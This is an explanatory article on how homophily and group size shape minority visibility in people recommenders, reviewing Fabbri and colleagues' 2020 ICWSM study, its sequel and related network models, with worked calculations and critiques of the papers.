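# Homophily and minority visibility in people recommenders: the study by Fabbri, Bonchi, Boratto and Castillo

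## Who-to-follow recommenders, homophily and how visibility is measured

A people recommender is an algorithm that suggests accounts for members of a social network to follow or connect with. Twitter's "Who to Follow" and Facebook's "People You May Know" are familiar examples. Their suggestions bring people followers, and therefore attention, so they affect the visibility of both individuals and groups. When a network contains a smaller and a larger group, such as women and men or teenagers and adults, a recommender may unintentionally give one group more than its share of the suggestions.

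Francesco Fabbri and Carlos Castillo of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, Francesco Bonchi of the ISI Foundation in Turin and Ludovico Boratto of the research centre Eurecat studied this problem in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, a paper for ICWSM 2020, an academic conference on social media. They ran standard recommenders on networks made up of a minority and a majority, and counted whom the recommenders suggested. They began with real networks, divided by gender or age, then used synthetic ones in which they could set the size and habits of each group. The results depended largely on homophily, the tendency of people to link to others of their own group. A homophilic minority received more than its share of recommendations, and a non-homophilic one received less.

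*WTF*, Twitter's own account of its recommender by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, stresses that following is one-way, so a user can follow someone who never follows back. The network is therefore a directed graph, in which people are nodes and a link runs from *u* to *v* whenever *u* follows *v*. A person's in-degree is the number of links pointing to them, which on Twitter is their follower count. In-degrees are very uneven. In August 2012, Twitter's active users had more than 20 billion follow links among them, and over 1,000 accounts had more than a million followers each. An account with a very high in-degree is called a hub.

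People recommenders perform link prediction. *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) defines this task as inferring, from a snapshot of a network, which new interactions are likely to occur soon. An algorithm that does this well will learn whatever patterns already shape the links, including homophily. Twitter used homophily deliberately, and Gupta and colleagues cite the principle as a reason to suggest similar users to one another.

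### The Instagram puzzle

Fabbri and his colleagues took their question from *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018), by Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau of Columbia University. Stoica (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness for Networked Algorithms*, borrows the term "glass ceiling" from sociology, where it means an unseen barrier that keeps minorities and women from top positions whatever their qualifications. In a network, the members with high in-degrees hold the top positions. The sign of a glass ceiling is that a group's share of the members shrinks as in-degree rises.

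The 2018 paper has a mathematical half and an empirical half, and at first sight they disagree.

In the mathematical half, a network grows one person at a time. The Morning Paper's detailed walk-through, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), gives the rules. Each newcomer is red with probability *r*, which is below one half, and otherwise blue, so red is the minority. The newcomer either picks an existing person at random or picks a person at random and copies one of that person's links. Copying favours people who already have many links, which is the rich-get-richer effect. The link always forms if the chosen person has the newcomer's colour, but only with probability ρ if the colours differ. If it doesn't form, the newcomer tries again. In the version with a recommender, some links come from a two-step random walk through the network, a simple stand-in for "people followed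 by people you follow".

Both groups then end up with power-law degree distributions, meaning that the number of people with degree *k* falls off roughly as $k^{-\beta}$. A larger β means fewer hubs. The theorem, as Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, states it, holds for any *r* between 0 and ½ and any ρ between 0 and 1:

$$\beta_{rec}(R) > \beta(R) > 3 > \beta(B) > \beta_{rec}(B)$$

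Red has fewer hubs than blue even without a recommender, and the recommender widens the gap on both sides. Small differences in β have a large effect among the people with the highest degree. For example, with invented exponents of 3.2 for red and 2.8 for blue, the ratio of red to blue people above a given degree drops by a factor of about 2.5 each time that degree rises tenfold.

The theory therefore predicts a glass ceiling for the minority, but in the Instagram data women faced one despite being the majority. The Columbia group crawled the data in 2014, before the site introduced automated suggestions. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) reports that the sample held 550,000 users, 54% of them women. Women made up 48% of users who had received likes or comments from at least ten others. The researchers also computed whom two common recommenders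 would suggest. Among users with at least ten recommendations, the share of women was 36% under Adamic-Adar (explained below) and 30% under the two-step walk. Among the most recommended 0.1%, it was 26% and 28%, respectively.

(A note on those numbers. Martineau words them as percentages *of women* who reached each threshold. But the matching figure for men at ten likes or comments is 52%, the two add up to 100, and The Morning Paper describes the chart behind them as the percentage of women among users at each level. The reading as shares is almost certainly the right one. Martineau also has women outnumbering men 54 to 46 in the top 0.1% by engagement, which is hard to square with Stoica, whose slides have men holding most of the high degrees.)

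The theorem and the data differed because the two groups were not equally homophilic. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on a man's photo as on a woman's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1. The theorem assumes the same ρ for both groups. If each group has its own ρ, the more homophilic group can gain more visibility even when it is smaller, because men give most of their attention to men, women divide theirs more evenly, and the two-step walk compounds the difference.

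This account is plausible, and it held up after a check for how much content people posted, though that check did not cover the content's quality. The evidence also comes largely from one network, in which the smaller group was the more homophilic one, so it cannot show how much of the effect is due to group size and how much to homophily. The 2020 study set out to provide networks in which the two vary separately.

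In another paper from 2018, Karimi and colleagues modelled how homophily affects the ranking of minorities by degree, without a recommender. Minorities did best in heterophilic networks, where people prefer to link to the other group. When everyone linked only to the other group, a minority of 20% received half of all link ends. Its share fell below 20% under moderate homophily, was lowest at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and returned to 20% only when the groups separated completely. This is mostly compatible with the 2020 result, though the two seem to conflict. In Karimi's main model, a single setting controls homophily in both groups, so the majority always avoids a homophilic minority and readily links to a heterophilic one. Fabbri and colleagues measure each group's homophily separately, which allows for a minority that links mostly to its own members while the majority has no preference,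 a much better situation for the minority.

### Measuring homophily and visibility

Write $s_m$ and $s_M$ for the minority's and the majority's shares of all members, so that the two add up to 1. The homophily of group *i* is

$$h_i = \frac{\text{links from group } i \text{ that stay inside group } i}{\text{all links from group } i} - s_i$$

Subtracting the group's share of the members corrects for its size. If people chose at random whom to follow, a group with 30% of the members would receive about 30% of everyone's links, including those from its own members, and $h$ would be about zero. If instead 72% of the links from a 30% minority go to its own members, then $h_m = 0.72 - 0.30 = 0.42$, and the group is homophilic. A group is heterophilic if $h$ is below zero and neutral if $h$ is near zero.

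The possible range of $h$ depends on the size of the group. A 30% minority can reach 0.7, but a 70% majority can reach only 0.3, at which point it is completely closed. An $h$ of 0.25 is therefore mild for the minority but close to total segregation for the majority.

Visibility is how often the recommender suggests a member in one round. For a group, $V_m$ or $V_M$ is its share of all the recommendations. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, a sequel with two of the same co-authors, use this plain share and call it exposure. The 2020 study compares the groups through disparate visibility:

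$$\Delta = \frac{V_m}{s_m} - \frac{V_M}{s_M}$$

Each fraction is 1 when a group receives exactly its share, so Δ is zero at parity. If a 30% minority receives 40% of the recommendations, Δ = 0.40/0.30 − 0.60/0.70 = 1.33 − 0.86, or about 0.48. Positive values favour the minority. (The sentence after this formula in the paper, where it is Equation 2, has the sign the wrong way round. The equation and the results section agree with each other, and they are the ones to follow.)

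A Δ of 0.48 does not mean much to most people, but it converts back into a share. Since $V_M = 1 - V_m$ and $s_M = 1 - s_m$, a little algebra gives

$$V_m = s_m(1 + \Delta \cdot s_M)$$

and here 0.30 × (1 + 0.476 × 0.70) = 0.40, as it should be. The conversion is worth doing whenever minorities of different sizes are in play. Ten percentage points above parity is a Δ of 0.48 for a 30% minority and 1.11 for a 10% minority. The scale is lopsided too: for the 30% minority it runs from −1.43, when the group gets no recommendations whatever, up to 3.33, when it gets all of them.

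*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines "visibility" differently, as the minority's fraction of the top 10% of members by PageRank, a score of how central someone is in the network. This measure can differ from $V_m$, because a minority could receive 40% of all suggestions, spread across its ordinary members, and still have nobody in the top 10%.

### How the four recommenders score a candidate

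For a user *u*, all four of the study's recommenders choose from the same pool of friends of friends, meaning people whom *u*'s followees follow but *u* does not. This restriction is partly practical, because a network of 500,000 people has about 250 billion possible follow links, and Gupta and colleagues call it impractical to evaluate every missing one even with Twitter's machinery. It also matches what real platforms do. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) report that most social networks rely on friend-of-friend methods, which typically outperform methods based on what people post. Because the pool is the same, any difference between two algorithms in the study must come from how they rank the candidates.

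**The random baseline**, the study's point of comparison, picks from the pool with equal chances. It is not fully neutral, because people with a great many followers appear in a great many pools, while those with no followers appear in none.

Su and colleagues worked out how strong this effect is for a recommender closely related to the baseline, which follows two links at random and recommends whoever is at the end. In a random network with fixed in- and out-degrees, the chance of ending at person *j* is almost exactly *j*'s in-degree divided by the total number of links. This is because the second step in effect follows a random link, and the chance that a random link points at *j* is proportional to *j*'s in-degree. An account with 1,000 followers is therefore recommended a hundred times as often as one with 10. The study's baseline favours popular accounts somewhat less, because it counts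 each candidate once, however many routes lead there.

**Adamic-Adar** scores a candidate by the neighbours that *u* and the candidate share. Each shared neighbour *z* adds $1/\log(\text{degree of } z)$ to the score, so, as Feelders puts it in *Data Mining*, a neighbour who is not heavily connected gets more weight. This is because sharing a celebrity as a neighbour is weak evidence of a connection. With natural logarithms, a shared neighbour with 10 connections adds 0.43 and one with 1,000 adds 0.14. In the directed version, *z* is someone *u* follows who follows the candidate. The discount depends on the degree of *z*, so a candidate who is a hub is not penalised and may well share many neighbours with *u*, although shared neighbours who are also hubs add less to the score.

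**SALSA** is a random-walk method that began in web search and became a core part of Twitter's recommender. In the version Gupta and colleagues describe, the system first uses random walks from *u* to find a "circle of trust" of about 500 accounts. It places these on the left of a two-sided graph and everyone they follow on the right. (Twitter's engineers call the left side "hubs", but the term doesn't mean popular accounts here.) The system then runs a random walk on this graph. Each step crosses two links, one forward and one backward, so a walk that starts on the right always lands on the right. The system recommends the accounts on the right where the walk lands most often. Over a long walk, visits to each of these accounts are proportional to the number of links it has from the left, so SALSA tends to favour accounts that are popular within the circle.

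**ALS**, for alternating least squares, treats people as a shop treats products. The method comes from Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, who wanted recommendations from behaviour such as purchases and viewing, where nobody states a dislike. Applied to follows, it starts from a table with a row for every follower, a column for every person they might follow, and an entry $p_{uv}$ that is 1 where *u* follows *v* and 0 elsewhere. Each person gets two short lists of numbers, $x_u$ for their tastes as a follower and $y_v$ for their appeal as someone to follow, and the score of a possible link is the product $x_u \cdot y_v$. The algorithm looks for the lists that minimise

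$$\sum_{u,v} c_{uv}\,(p_{uv} - x_u \cdot y_v)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_v \lVert y_v\rVert^2\Big)$$

The confidence weight $c_{uv}$ is high for actual follows and low for missing ones, because not following someone may only mean not knowing they exist. The λ term keeps the numbers in the $x$'s and $y$'s small. Solving for all of them at once is hard, but fixing the $y$'s makes finding the best $x$'s an ordinary least-squares problem, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between the two until the values barely change. Someone with three followers has a column that is nearly all zeros, which pulls their $y$ towards zero and lowers their scores, whereas the many ones in a hub's column counteract that pull.

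So ALS and SALSA are the two recommenders most biased towards hubs. Fabbri and colleagues found the same in the sequel's simulations, where Adamic-Adar stayed close to the random baseline.

### Ten people

The 2020 study illustrates the role of in-group links with a network of ten people, seven in the majority and three in the minority. The example below uses the same group sizes, but its links are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and differ from the paper's drawing. A to G are the majority, X, Y and Z are the minority, and everyone follows two people. The majority is nearly neutral, with 10 of its 14 links going to other majority members. In the first version, each minority member follows one other minority member, so $h_m = 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. The second version differs only in that those three links go to majority members, so $h_m = -0.3$.

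| Person | Follows | Candidates, first version | Candidates, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, X | C, E, **Y** | C, D, E |
| B | C, E | D, F, **Y**, **Z** | D, F, **Y**, **Z** |
| C | D, Y | E, G, **Z** | A, E, G |
| D | E, G | A, F, **X**, **Z** | A, F, **X**, **Z** |
| E | F, Z | B, G, **X** | B, C, G |
| F | B, G | A, C, E, **X** | A, C, E, **X** |
| G | A, X | B, **Y** | B, D |
| X | B and Y, then B and D | C, E, **Z** | C, E, G |
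| Y | E and Z, then E and A | F, G, **X** | B, F, **X**, **Z** |
| Z | G and X, then G and C | A, B, **Y** | A, D, **X**, **Y** |

In this example, the random baseline gives everyone one suggestion. In the first version, one of A's three candidates is from the minority, which counts as a third of a minority recommendation. Two of B's four are, which counts as a half, and the rest of the column is calculated the same way. The total is 3.75 out of 10, so $V_m$ is 37.5% and Δ is +0.36. In the second version, which redirects three of the twenty links, the total is 2.25, so $V_m$ is 22.5% and the minority's advantage becomes an equally large disadvantage, with Δ at −0.36.

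The whole of that change happens on the screens of A, C, E and G, the four majority members who follow somebody in the minority. Take A, who follows X. When X follows Y, A's connection to X leads on to a second minority member. When X follows D instead, it leads straight back to the majority. The minority members themselves see, in total, exactly as many minority suggestions as before. (Part of the change is plain popularity: the three redirected links also cut the minority's share of all followers from 35% to 20%.)

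Ranking the candidates can undo some of this. In the first version, C can reach E by two routes, through D and through Y, but Z by only one, so Adamic-Adar would suggest E. The same happens for users E, G and X. In all four cases the candidate with two routes is B, E or G, each a majority member with three followers, the most anyone has in this network. Where a minority has more of the hubs, the same ranking step favours the minority.

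## What one round of recommendations does to minority and majority

The 2020 study uses four real networks, each a sample of 500,000 users. Three come from Tuenti, a social network once known as the Spanish Facebook, and one from Pokec, its Slovak counterpart. Tuenti-16 and Tuenti-30 divide users by age, at 16 and 30, and Tuenti-gender divides them by gender. Fabbri and colleagues gave every user five recommendations, or 2.5 million per run.

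| Network | s_m | Δ, random baseline | Minority's share of suggestions, random baseline | Effect of switching to ALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuenti-16 | 30% | +0.149 | 33% | widens the minority's advantage |
| Pokec | 46% | +0.310 | 54% | widens it, to a share of about 68% |
| Tuenti-30 | 4% | −0.333 | 2.7% | narrows the minority's shortfall |
| Tuenti-gender | 39% | −0.149 | 35% | widens the shortfall, to a share of about 33% |

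(The shares in the fourth column come from the conversion formula given earlier.)

The minority gains visibility in two networks and loses it in the other two, and the random baseline produces the same split. In Pokec, the baseline puts the minority about 8 percentage points above parity, and ALS adds another 14. In Tuenti-gender, the baseline accounts for more than half of the minority's six-point loss. So a good part of the disparity comes from the network's structure and the friend-of-friend rule rather than the ranking algorithm.

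ALS usually has a larger effect in the same direction, as expected of a method that favours hubs. Tuenti-30 is the exception, perhaps because ALS picks up the few older users' preference for one another, which a random pick ignores. The results are not enough to confirm or rule out this explanation.

### Why the minority gains in some networks and loses in others

A short calculation from the study's figures for group size and homophily explains most of the pattern. Suppose that members of both groups send out equally many links on average. By the definition of homophily, a fraction $s_m + h_m$ of the minority's links stay inside the minority. A fraction $s_M + h_M$ of the majority's links stay inside the majority, so the rest, which equals $s_m - h_M$, go to the minority. The minority's share of all incoming links is then

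$$s_m(s_m + h_m) + s_M(s_m - h_M) = s_m + s_m h_m - s_M h_M$$

If recommendations followed incoming links exactly, disparate visibility would be

$$\Delta = \frac{h_m}{s_M} - \frac{h_M}{s_m}$$

For Tuenti-16, Pokec, Tuenti-30 and Tuenti-gender, the formula gives about 0.13, 0.22, −0.42 and −0.15. The random baseline gave 0.149, 0.310, −0.333 and −0.149. The results are close for a formula that leaves out hubs, shared neighbours and the links a user already has, but four networks are a small sample.

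(Recommendations go to people two links away, so one might expect a two-link version of the sum to do better. It doesn't. Following a second link gives 0.21 for Tuenti-16 and −0.46 for Tuenti-30, which overshoots in both cases.)

The formula qualifies the study's main finding, because a homophilic minority gains visibility only when $s_m h_m$ is larger than $s_M h_M$. Since the majority is bigger, it needs less homophily to offset the minority's. In Tuenti-16, $h_m$ is 0.42, three times the $h_M$ of about 0.14, but the products are 0.126 and 0.098, so the minority gains only slightly. A minority of 5% would need an $h_m$ 19 times $h_M$ to break even.

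Tuenti-30 shows that looking at the minority alone can mislead. The minority makes up 4% of the network but keeps about 12% of its links inside the group, three times what chance would give. This is homophily in the ordinary sense, but the study treats the group as not homophilic because its $h_m$ is only about 0.08. The measure subtracts the group's share of the network from its share of internal links, which can make homophily in a tiny group look small. Dividing by the group's share might be better.

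The majority's $h_M$ is about 0.02, around half of the 0.04 it would reach in this network if the majority never linked to the minority. Out of every 100 links that the majority sends, 2 reach the minority instead of the expected 4. The minority's preference for linking to its own members can't make up for this, because 4% of the members send only about 4% of the links.

Other researchers have had the same problem with small groups. Complexity Science Hub's *New study challenges conventional method for measuring homophily* describes work by Fariba Karimi and Marcos Oliveira on assortativity, a standard measure of how much links tend to connect similar people. On GitHub, a site for programmers where about 6% of users are women, the usual measure showed no gender homophily among followers, but a version adjusted for group size did. In their sequel to the 2020 study, Fabbri and colleagues also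 note that the definition of $h$ includes group size. To separate the effect of size from that of homophily, they use the plain fraction of the minority's links that go to other minority members.

### What the links are, and who the minority is

In the Tuenti data, a link from *u* to *v* means that *u* posted on *v*'s wall, the public message board on a user's profile. This is closer to conversation than to subscribing, so the word "follow" fits only loosely. The Tuenti-16 sample is also much denser than the full network it came from, with 2,813,744 links (5.6 per user) compared with 17,830,103 links among 8,983,560 users (2.0 per user). The results therefore describe the busier part of Tuenti.

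The sampling method can affect how visible a minority appears. In *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes*, Wagner, Singer and colleagues (2017) generated networks with a 20% minority, sampled them by four methods, and checked whether the minority's share of the 100 members with the most links stayed the same. In a moderately heterophilic network, the minority held close to 80% of those places, but it held about 40% in a random sample of a tenth of the members. Samples collected by a random walk, which visits well-connected people more often, were the most accurate overall. A sample that leans towards busy users is therefore not necessarily bad for measuring minority visibility, but Wagner and colleagues tested only undirected networks, in which a link has no sender or receiver.

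The direction of links is a particular worry for Pokec. SNAP's *Pokec social network*, the dataset's official page, lists 30,622,564 directed links. The 2020 study gives about 22.3 million, the number Wagner and colleagues obtained by treating every friendship as undirected. If the study used that version, every Pokec link in effect runs both ways, and the minority receives exactly as many links as it sends. Any surplus of incoming links would then have to come from minority members being more active, which the calculation above assumes they are not. Pokec is also the network where that calculation misses by the most in the minority's favour (0.22 against 0.310), though this may be a coincidence.

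The study labels the 39% minority in Tuenti-gender as female, which would mean that women receive about 33% of the suggestions under ALS. That label is hard to reconcile with *Gender homophily in online dyadic and triadic relationships* (Laniado, Volkovich and colleagues, 2016), which Fabbri and colleagues cite in their sequel as the reference for the Tuenti data. That paper reports 4,784,975 women among 9,684,634 users, or 49%. Among the 4.8 million users who exchanged wall messages during a three-month period, 53% were women, and women exchanged messages with more people than men did. A sample that leans towards busy users should therefore contain more women than the full network, but 39% is well below both figures.

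The pattern of links also matches the situation in which a minority should lose visibility. Laniado and colleagues publish counts from which one can calculate that 62% of women's exchanges were with other women, while 47% of men's were with other men. Subtracting each group's share of the users gives $h$ of about 0.10 for women and almost exactly zero for men. Men are thus the slightly smaller group, with no homophily, and women are the larger group, with some.

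So the gender labels may be reversed, and the under-recommended minority in Tuenti may have been men. This isn't certain, because the two papers must have used different subsets of the data. Laniado and colleagues found 62 million pairs who had written to each other, more than three times the number of links that Fabbri and colleagues report for the whole network. The value of Δ is the same whichever gender was the minority. But Tuenti-gender isn't reliable evidence that recommenders disadvantage women until someone checks the label.

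### Visibility inside each group

A few people may account for much of a group's share of visibility. In Pokec, the minority made up 58% to 65% of the most visible 10% of users, depending on the recommender, compared with 46% of all users. In Tuenti-gender, it made up 32% to 37% of the most visible 10%, compared with 39% of all users. The minority was therefore overrepresented among the most visible users in Pokec and underrepresented in Tuenti-gender, the same pattern as in the group totals.

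The suggestions were also distributed more unequally within the minority than within the majority, so even when the minority has an advantage as a group, its typical member may gain little from it. Δ does not reflect this inequality, because it would be the same if one minority member received all of the group's recommendations.

Fabbri and colleagues also claim that individual minority members are at a disadvantage compared with majority members of equal in-degree. If true, this would matter because even a minority with plenty of recommendations would be getting fewer than its popularity warrants. The evidence is a ranking of users by the number of recommendations they receive per follower, and I don't think such a ranking can support the claim.

 

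The ten-person network from earlier shows the problem. In its first version, under the random baseline, majority members C, A and F receive the most suggestions per follower, between 0.83 and 0.92, and each has exactly one follower. X, from the minority, has three followers and receives 0.39 suggestions per follower, which puts X near the bottom. But majority members B, E and G also have three followers each, and they average 1.14 suggestions each, compared with X's 1.17. People with equal in-degree fare about equally here, yet three majority members top the list because ranking by suggestions per follower favours people with few followers. With a recommender that strongly favours hubs, the ranking would instead favour whichever group has more hubs.

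A fair test would compare minority and majority users within the same in-degree band. It might well find a disadvantage, because friend-of-friend recommenders reach people through their followers' own followers, so two users with 50 followers each can appear in very different numbers of candidate pools. The study's synthetic networks reproduce the claimed disadvantage only in part, which is another reason to treat the claim as unsettled.

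### Synthetic networks

For the synthetic networks, Fabbri and colleagues adapted a generator from Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, who built it to study why people misjudge how common a trait such as smoking is. The network grows one person at a time. A newcomer *w* links to an existing person *v* with probability

$$\phi_{wv} = \frac{\rho_{wv}\,k_v}{\sum_u \rho_{wu}\,k_u}$$

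where $k_v$ is the number of links that *v* already has, and the sum runs over everyone in the network. The factor $k_v$ produces the rich-get-richer effect. The parameter ρ, which Lee and colleagues write as *h*, is the newcomer's preference for their own group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $1 - \rho$ applies to the other group. At 0.5 the newcomer doesn't care about groups. (This is not the ρ of the Columbia model, which was the chance of accepting a link to the other colour.)

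Each group can have its own ρ. Lee and colleagues compared their generator with six real networks. A single shared value worked for most of them but failed for GitHub, where the groups differ most in homophily. With separate values, the generated networks matched all six.

The 2020 study needed directed networks, but the original generator makes undirected ones. Fabbri and colleagues generated networks of 10,000 people in four settings, S1 to S4, with ten runs each, and varied the minority's size from 5% to 45%. The simulations supported the conclusion from the real data that homophily raised or lowered a group's visibility by an amount that depended on the group's size and the recommender.

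The growth rule itself shows why. Let *q* be the minority's share of all link ends. A newcomer from the minority links inside the group with probability

$$p_m = \frac{\rho_m q}{\rho_m q + (1-\rho_m)(1-q)}$$

and a newcomer from the majority links to the minority with probability

$$p_M = \frac{(1-\rho_M)\, q}{(1-\rho_M)\, q + \rho_M(1-q)}$$

The minority's share of incoming links is $R = s_m p_m + s_M p_M$. Every link has one end at its sender and one at its receiver, so in the long run $q = (s_m + R)/2$, and one can solve for *R*. The table gives the results for a 30% minority, calculated from the original undirected rule rather than taken from the study's simulations.

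| Preferences | ρ_m | ρ_M | h_m | h_M | Minority's share of incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group has any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Minority prefers its own | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.43 | −0.10 | 50% |
| Minority prefers the majority | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.22 | +0.05 | 20% |
| Majority prefers its own | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.10 | +0.24 | 10% |
| Both prefer their own | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.30 | +0.22 | 24% |

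In the row where only the majority prefers its own group, the minority has no preference, yet its measured homophily is −0.10. This is because the majority's preference has made minority members unpopular, and newcomers of both groups favour popular people. The minority ends up with a third of its fair share of links. Someone who looked only at $h_m$ would conclude that the minority was heterophilic and had lost visibility through its own choices, when the loss was due entirely to the majority's preference.

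The minority's share of incoming links also depends on its size. With the preferences in the second row, a 5% minority receives 6.4% of incoming links and a 45% minority receives 69%. A small group that favours itself gains little because most newcomers come from outside it.

The same equations can be used to estimate ρ from the link shares in Tuenti-30. The minority is 4% of the population, and 12% of its links stay within the group, compared with 98% for the majority. These figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.8 for the minority and 0.6 for the majority. By this measure, the supposedly non-homophilic minority has the stronger preference for its own group, as strong as the minority's in the second row of the table. It still receives only about 2.4% of the links because the majority's preference, though milder, is shared by 96% of the population.

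These results all concern a single round of recommendations. Fabbri and colleagues later called this the main limitation of the 2020 study, because when users accept suggestions, the new links change the network from which the recommender draws its next suggestions.

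## What repeated rounds of recommendations do

The suggestions that users accept in one round affect the recommendations in the next, which researchers call a feedback loop. A small advantage in the first round might therefore grow, level off or disappear.

In the follow-up to the 2020 study, Fabbri and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendations. In each round, the recommender trains on the current network, and the simulation picks 20% of users at random to represent those who are online. Each receives three suggestions from the usual friend-of-friend pool, accepts one on average, and never sees the rejected ones again. Nobody joins the network, finds a contact without the recommender, or unfollows anyone.

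The average user is online in four of the 20 rounds and so gains about four links. The network starts with 5.6 links per user, so recommendations account for roughly 40% of all links by the end. That share is large enough that any effect of the loop should be easy to see.

The starting network is Tuenti-16, called G0 here. To make four variants of it, the researchers relabelled random users until the minority was the size they wanted, then redirected links until each group had the intended homophily.

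| Network | s_m | h_m | h_M | Minority's links that stay inside | Minority's share of incoming links at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | 30% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 72% | 33% |
| G1 | 10% | 0.40 | 0 | 50% | 14% |
| G2 | 45% | 0.50 | 0 | 95% | 67.5% |
| G3 | 30% | −0.25 | 0 | 5% | 22.5% |
| G4 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 90% | 34% |

The last column comes from the incoming-link formula in the previous section. In G1, the relabelling turns two thirds of the original minority into majority members, so the labels no longer match the real users' social circles.

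### Which minorities gain exposure

The minority's exposure, its share of all recommendations, rises in G1, G2 and G4, where the minority is homophilic. Under ALS, exposure rises quickly and then levels off, while under SALSA it is still rising at round 20. Adamic-Adar and the random baseline give the minority a much smaller advantage. The results for G0 are almost identical to those for G4. The heterophilic minority in G3 is the only one whose exposure is below its share of the population, and its exposure falls only slightly further over the rounds.

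A short calculation helps to explain this. Suppose the recommender follows two links at random and suggests whoever is at the end. Let *R* be the minority's share of incoming links, which is also the chance that the first link ends in the minority. From there, the second link stays in the minority with probability $s_m + h_m$. From the majority, it crosses to the minority with probability $s_m - h_M$. Adding the two routes gives the minority's share of suggestions, *T*, and some rearranging leads to

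$$T - s_m = (R - s_m)(1 + h_m + h_M)$$

The second link therefore multiplies the minority's existing surplus or shortfall by $1 + h_m + h_M$. If the two values of *h* add up to more than zero, the gap widens, whichever group it favours. If they add up to less than zero, it narrows. (This is the two-link version that overshot on the real networks earlier, so its directions deserve more trust than its sizes.)

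The multiplier is 1.4 in G1, 1.5 in G2 and 1.8 in G4, which all point to a growing advantage. In G3 it is 0.75, which should move the minority back towards parity. The minority's exposure fell slightly instead, most of all under ALS and SALSA, so the bias of those two algorithms towards hubs probably outweighs the multiplier's effect.

The same algebra explains why the two studies differ when both groups are homophilic. The 2020 simulations slightly favoured the majority, whereas G4 favours the minority. Which group is favoured depends on whether $s_m h_m$ is larger than $s_M h_M$. In G4, *h* is 0.6 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority, so the products are 0.18 and 0.14 and the minority starts ahead. If both groups had an *h* of 0.2, the products would be 0.06 and 0.14, and the majority would start ahead. Fabbri and colleagues write that recommenders still increase the minority's exposure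 when both groups are homophilic. This holds for minorities like the one in G4, but not in general.

### A few accounts receive most of the suggestions

The sequel also tracks inequality among individuals, using the Gini coefficient of in-degree, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of them. The coefficient rose in both groups in every network, quickly under ALS and SALSA and slowly under the other two recommenders.

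The most striking case is G1, where the 1% of the minority with the most followers received more than 75% of the minority's exposure after five rounds of ALS. The minority in G1 has 50,000 members, so about 500 accounts received most of that exposure, and the other 49,500, who make up 9.9% of the network, shared the rest. For those 49,500 to receive 9.9% of all recommendations, the minority as a whole would need about 40%, four times its share of the population. A homophilic minority can thus receive much more than its proportional share of recommendations while nearly all of its members receive less than theirs.

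Exposure can also become concentrated within the majority. In G3, where the majority has no preference for either group, ALS was recommending only the top 3% of majority members after 15 rounds. With Adamic-Adar, exposure did not become more concentrated over time in the same way, but about 20% of users received 75% of it from the beginning.

### Acceptance behaviour, homophily and group size

Fabbri and colleagues tested several rules for how users respond to the three suggestions. Lazy users always take the first, and random users pick any of the three with equal probability. Position-biased users prefer suggestions near the top, choosing the first about 47% of the time, the second 30% and the third 23%. Under a mixed rule, each user picks one of these strategies anew in every round. On G0, the minority's exposure changed in much the same way under all of these rules. Longer lists also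 made little difference, and having fewer users online only slowed the process.

This result covers only a narrow range of user behavior. Under every rule, users accept about one suggestion per list, and the rules differ only in which of three similarly ranked people users choose. No rule includes a preference for the user's own group. If people accept in-group suggestions more often, as homophily would suggest, acceptance behavior could matter a good deal. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this omission and leave it to future work.

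Fabbri and colleagues also contradict themselves on the roles of homophily and group size. They tested nine further networks, combining minorities of 10%, 30% and 45% with three levels of in-group linking, and measured the minority's exposure in each round relative to the first. In Observation 3 of the preprint, they attribute the speed of the change to homophily and its severity mostly to group size. In the paragraph just before it, they say that homophily affects the severity but not the speed, and that group size affects the speed but not the severity. When they published the study in May 2022, they kept the explanation from Observation 3 in the abstract.

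The paragraph's reading fits better with the 2020 finding that size matters less than homophily. But the published reading may also be partly true, because a group's size limits how much its exposure can grow relative to its starting level, even if homophily drives the change. A 45% minority that keeps 95% of its links inside the group starts with about 67.5% of incoming links, so if its exposure starts near that level, it can grow by a factor of 1.5 at most. A 10% minority with the same in-group linking starts at about 18.5% and could grow more than fivefold. The safest reading is that homophily determines whether a minority's exposure rises or falls, while the group's size partly determines how much it can rise. Neither version of Observation 3 should be cited as an established result.

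### When new links replace old ones

Real users also drop contacts, which Ferrara, Espín-Noboa and colleagues (2022) simulated in *Link recommendations*. They ran 30 rounds on synthetic networks of 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority. In each round, everyone followed the algorithm's top suggestion and dropped one existing link at random. The number of links stayed constant, but someone who started with 30, about the average, kept only about 11 of the original links to the end.

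They compared five algorithms:

- Personalized PageRank takes random walks that keep restarting from the user, and recommends the account they visit most.
- Who-to-follow is Twitter's method, a circle of trust (here ten accounts) followed by SALSA.
- Two-hops counts the two-step paths from the user to each candidate.
- Common-followed recommends people who follow the same accounts as the user.
- Node2Vec takes many short random walks from each person and uses them to give everyone a list of 64 numbers. People with similar surroundings in the network get similar lists, and the algorithm recommends the closest match.

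Visibility here means the minority's share of the top 10% of positions by PageRank, which is 100 positions. Ferrara and colleagues varied each group's preference for its own members, ρ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where 0.5 is neutral, and covered all 121 combinations.

Personalized PageRank, Who-to-follow and two-hops behaved alike, leaving the minority's visibility roughly unchanged in most networks. When they did change it, they reduced it more often than they raised it. The two-link calculation reproduces this pattern well. The percentages below come from the growth rule behind these networks, and the last column gives the simulation results for these three algorithms.

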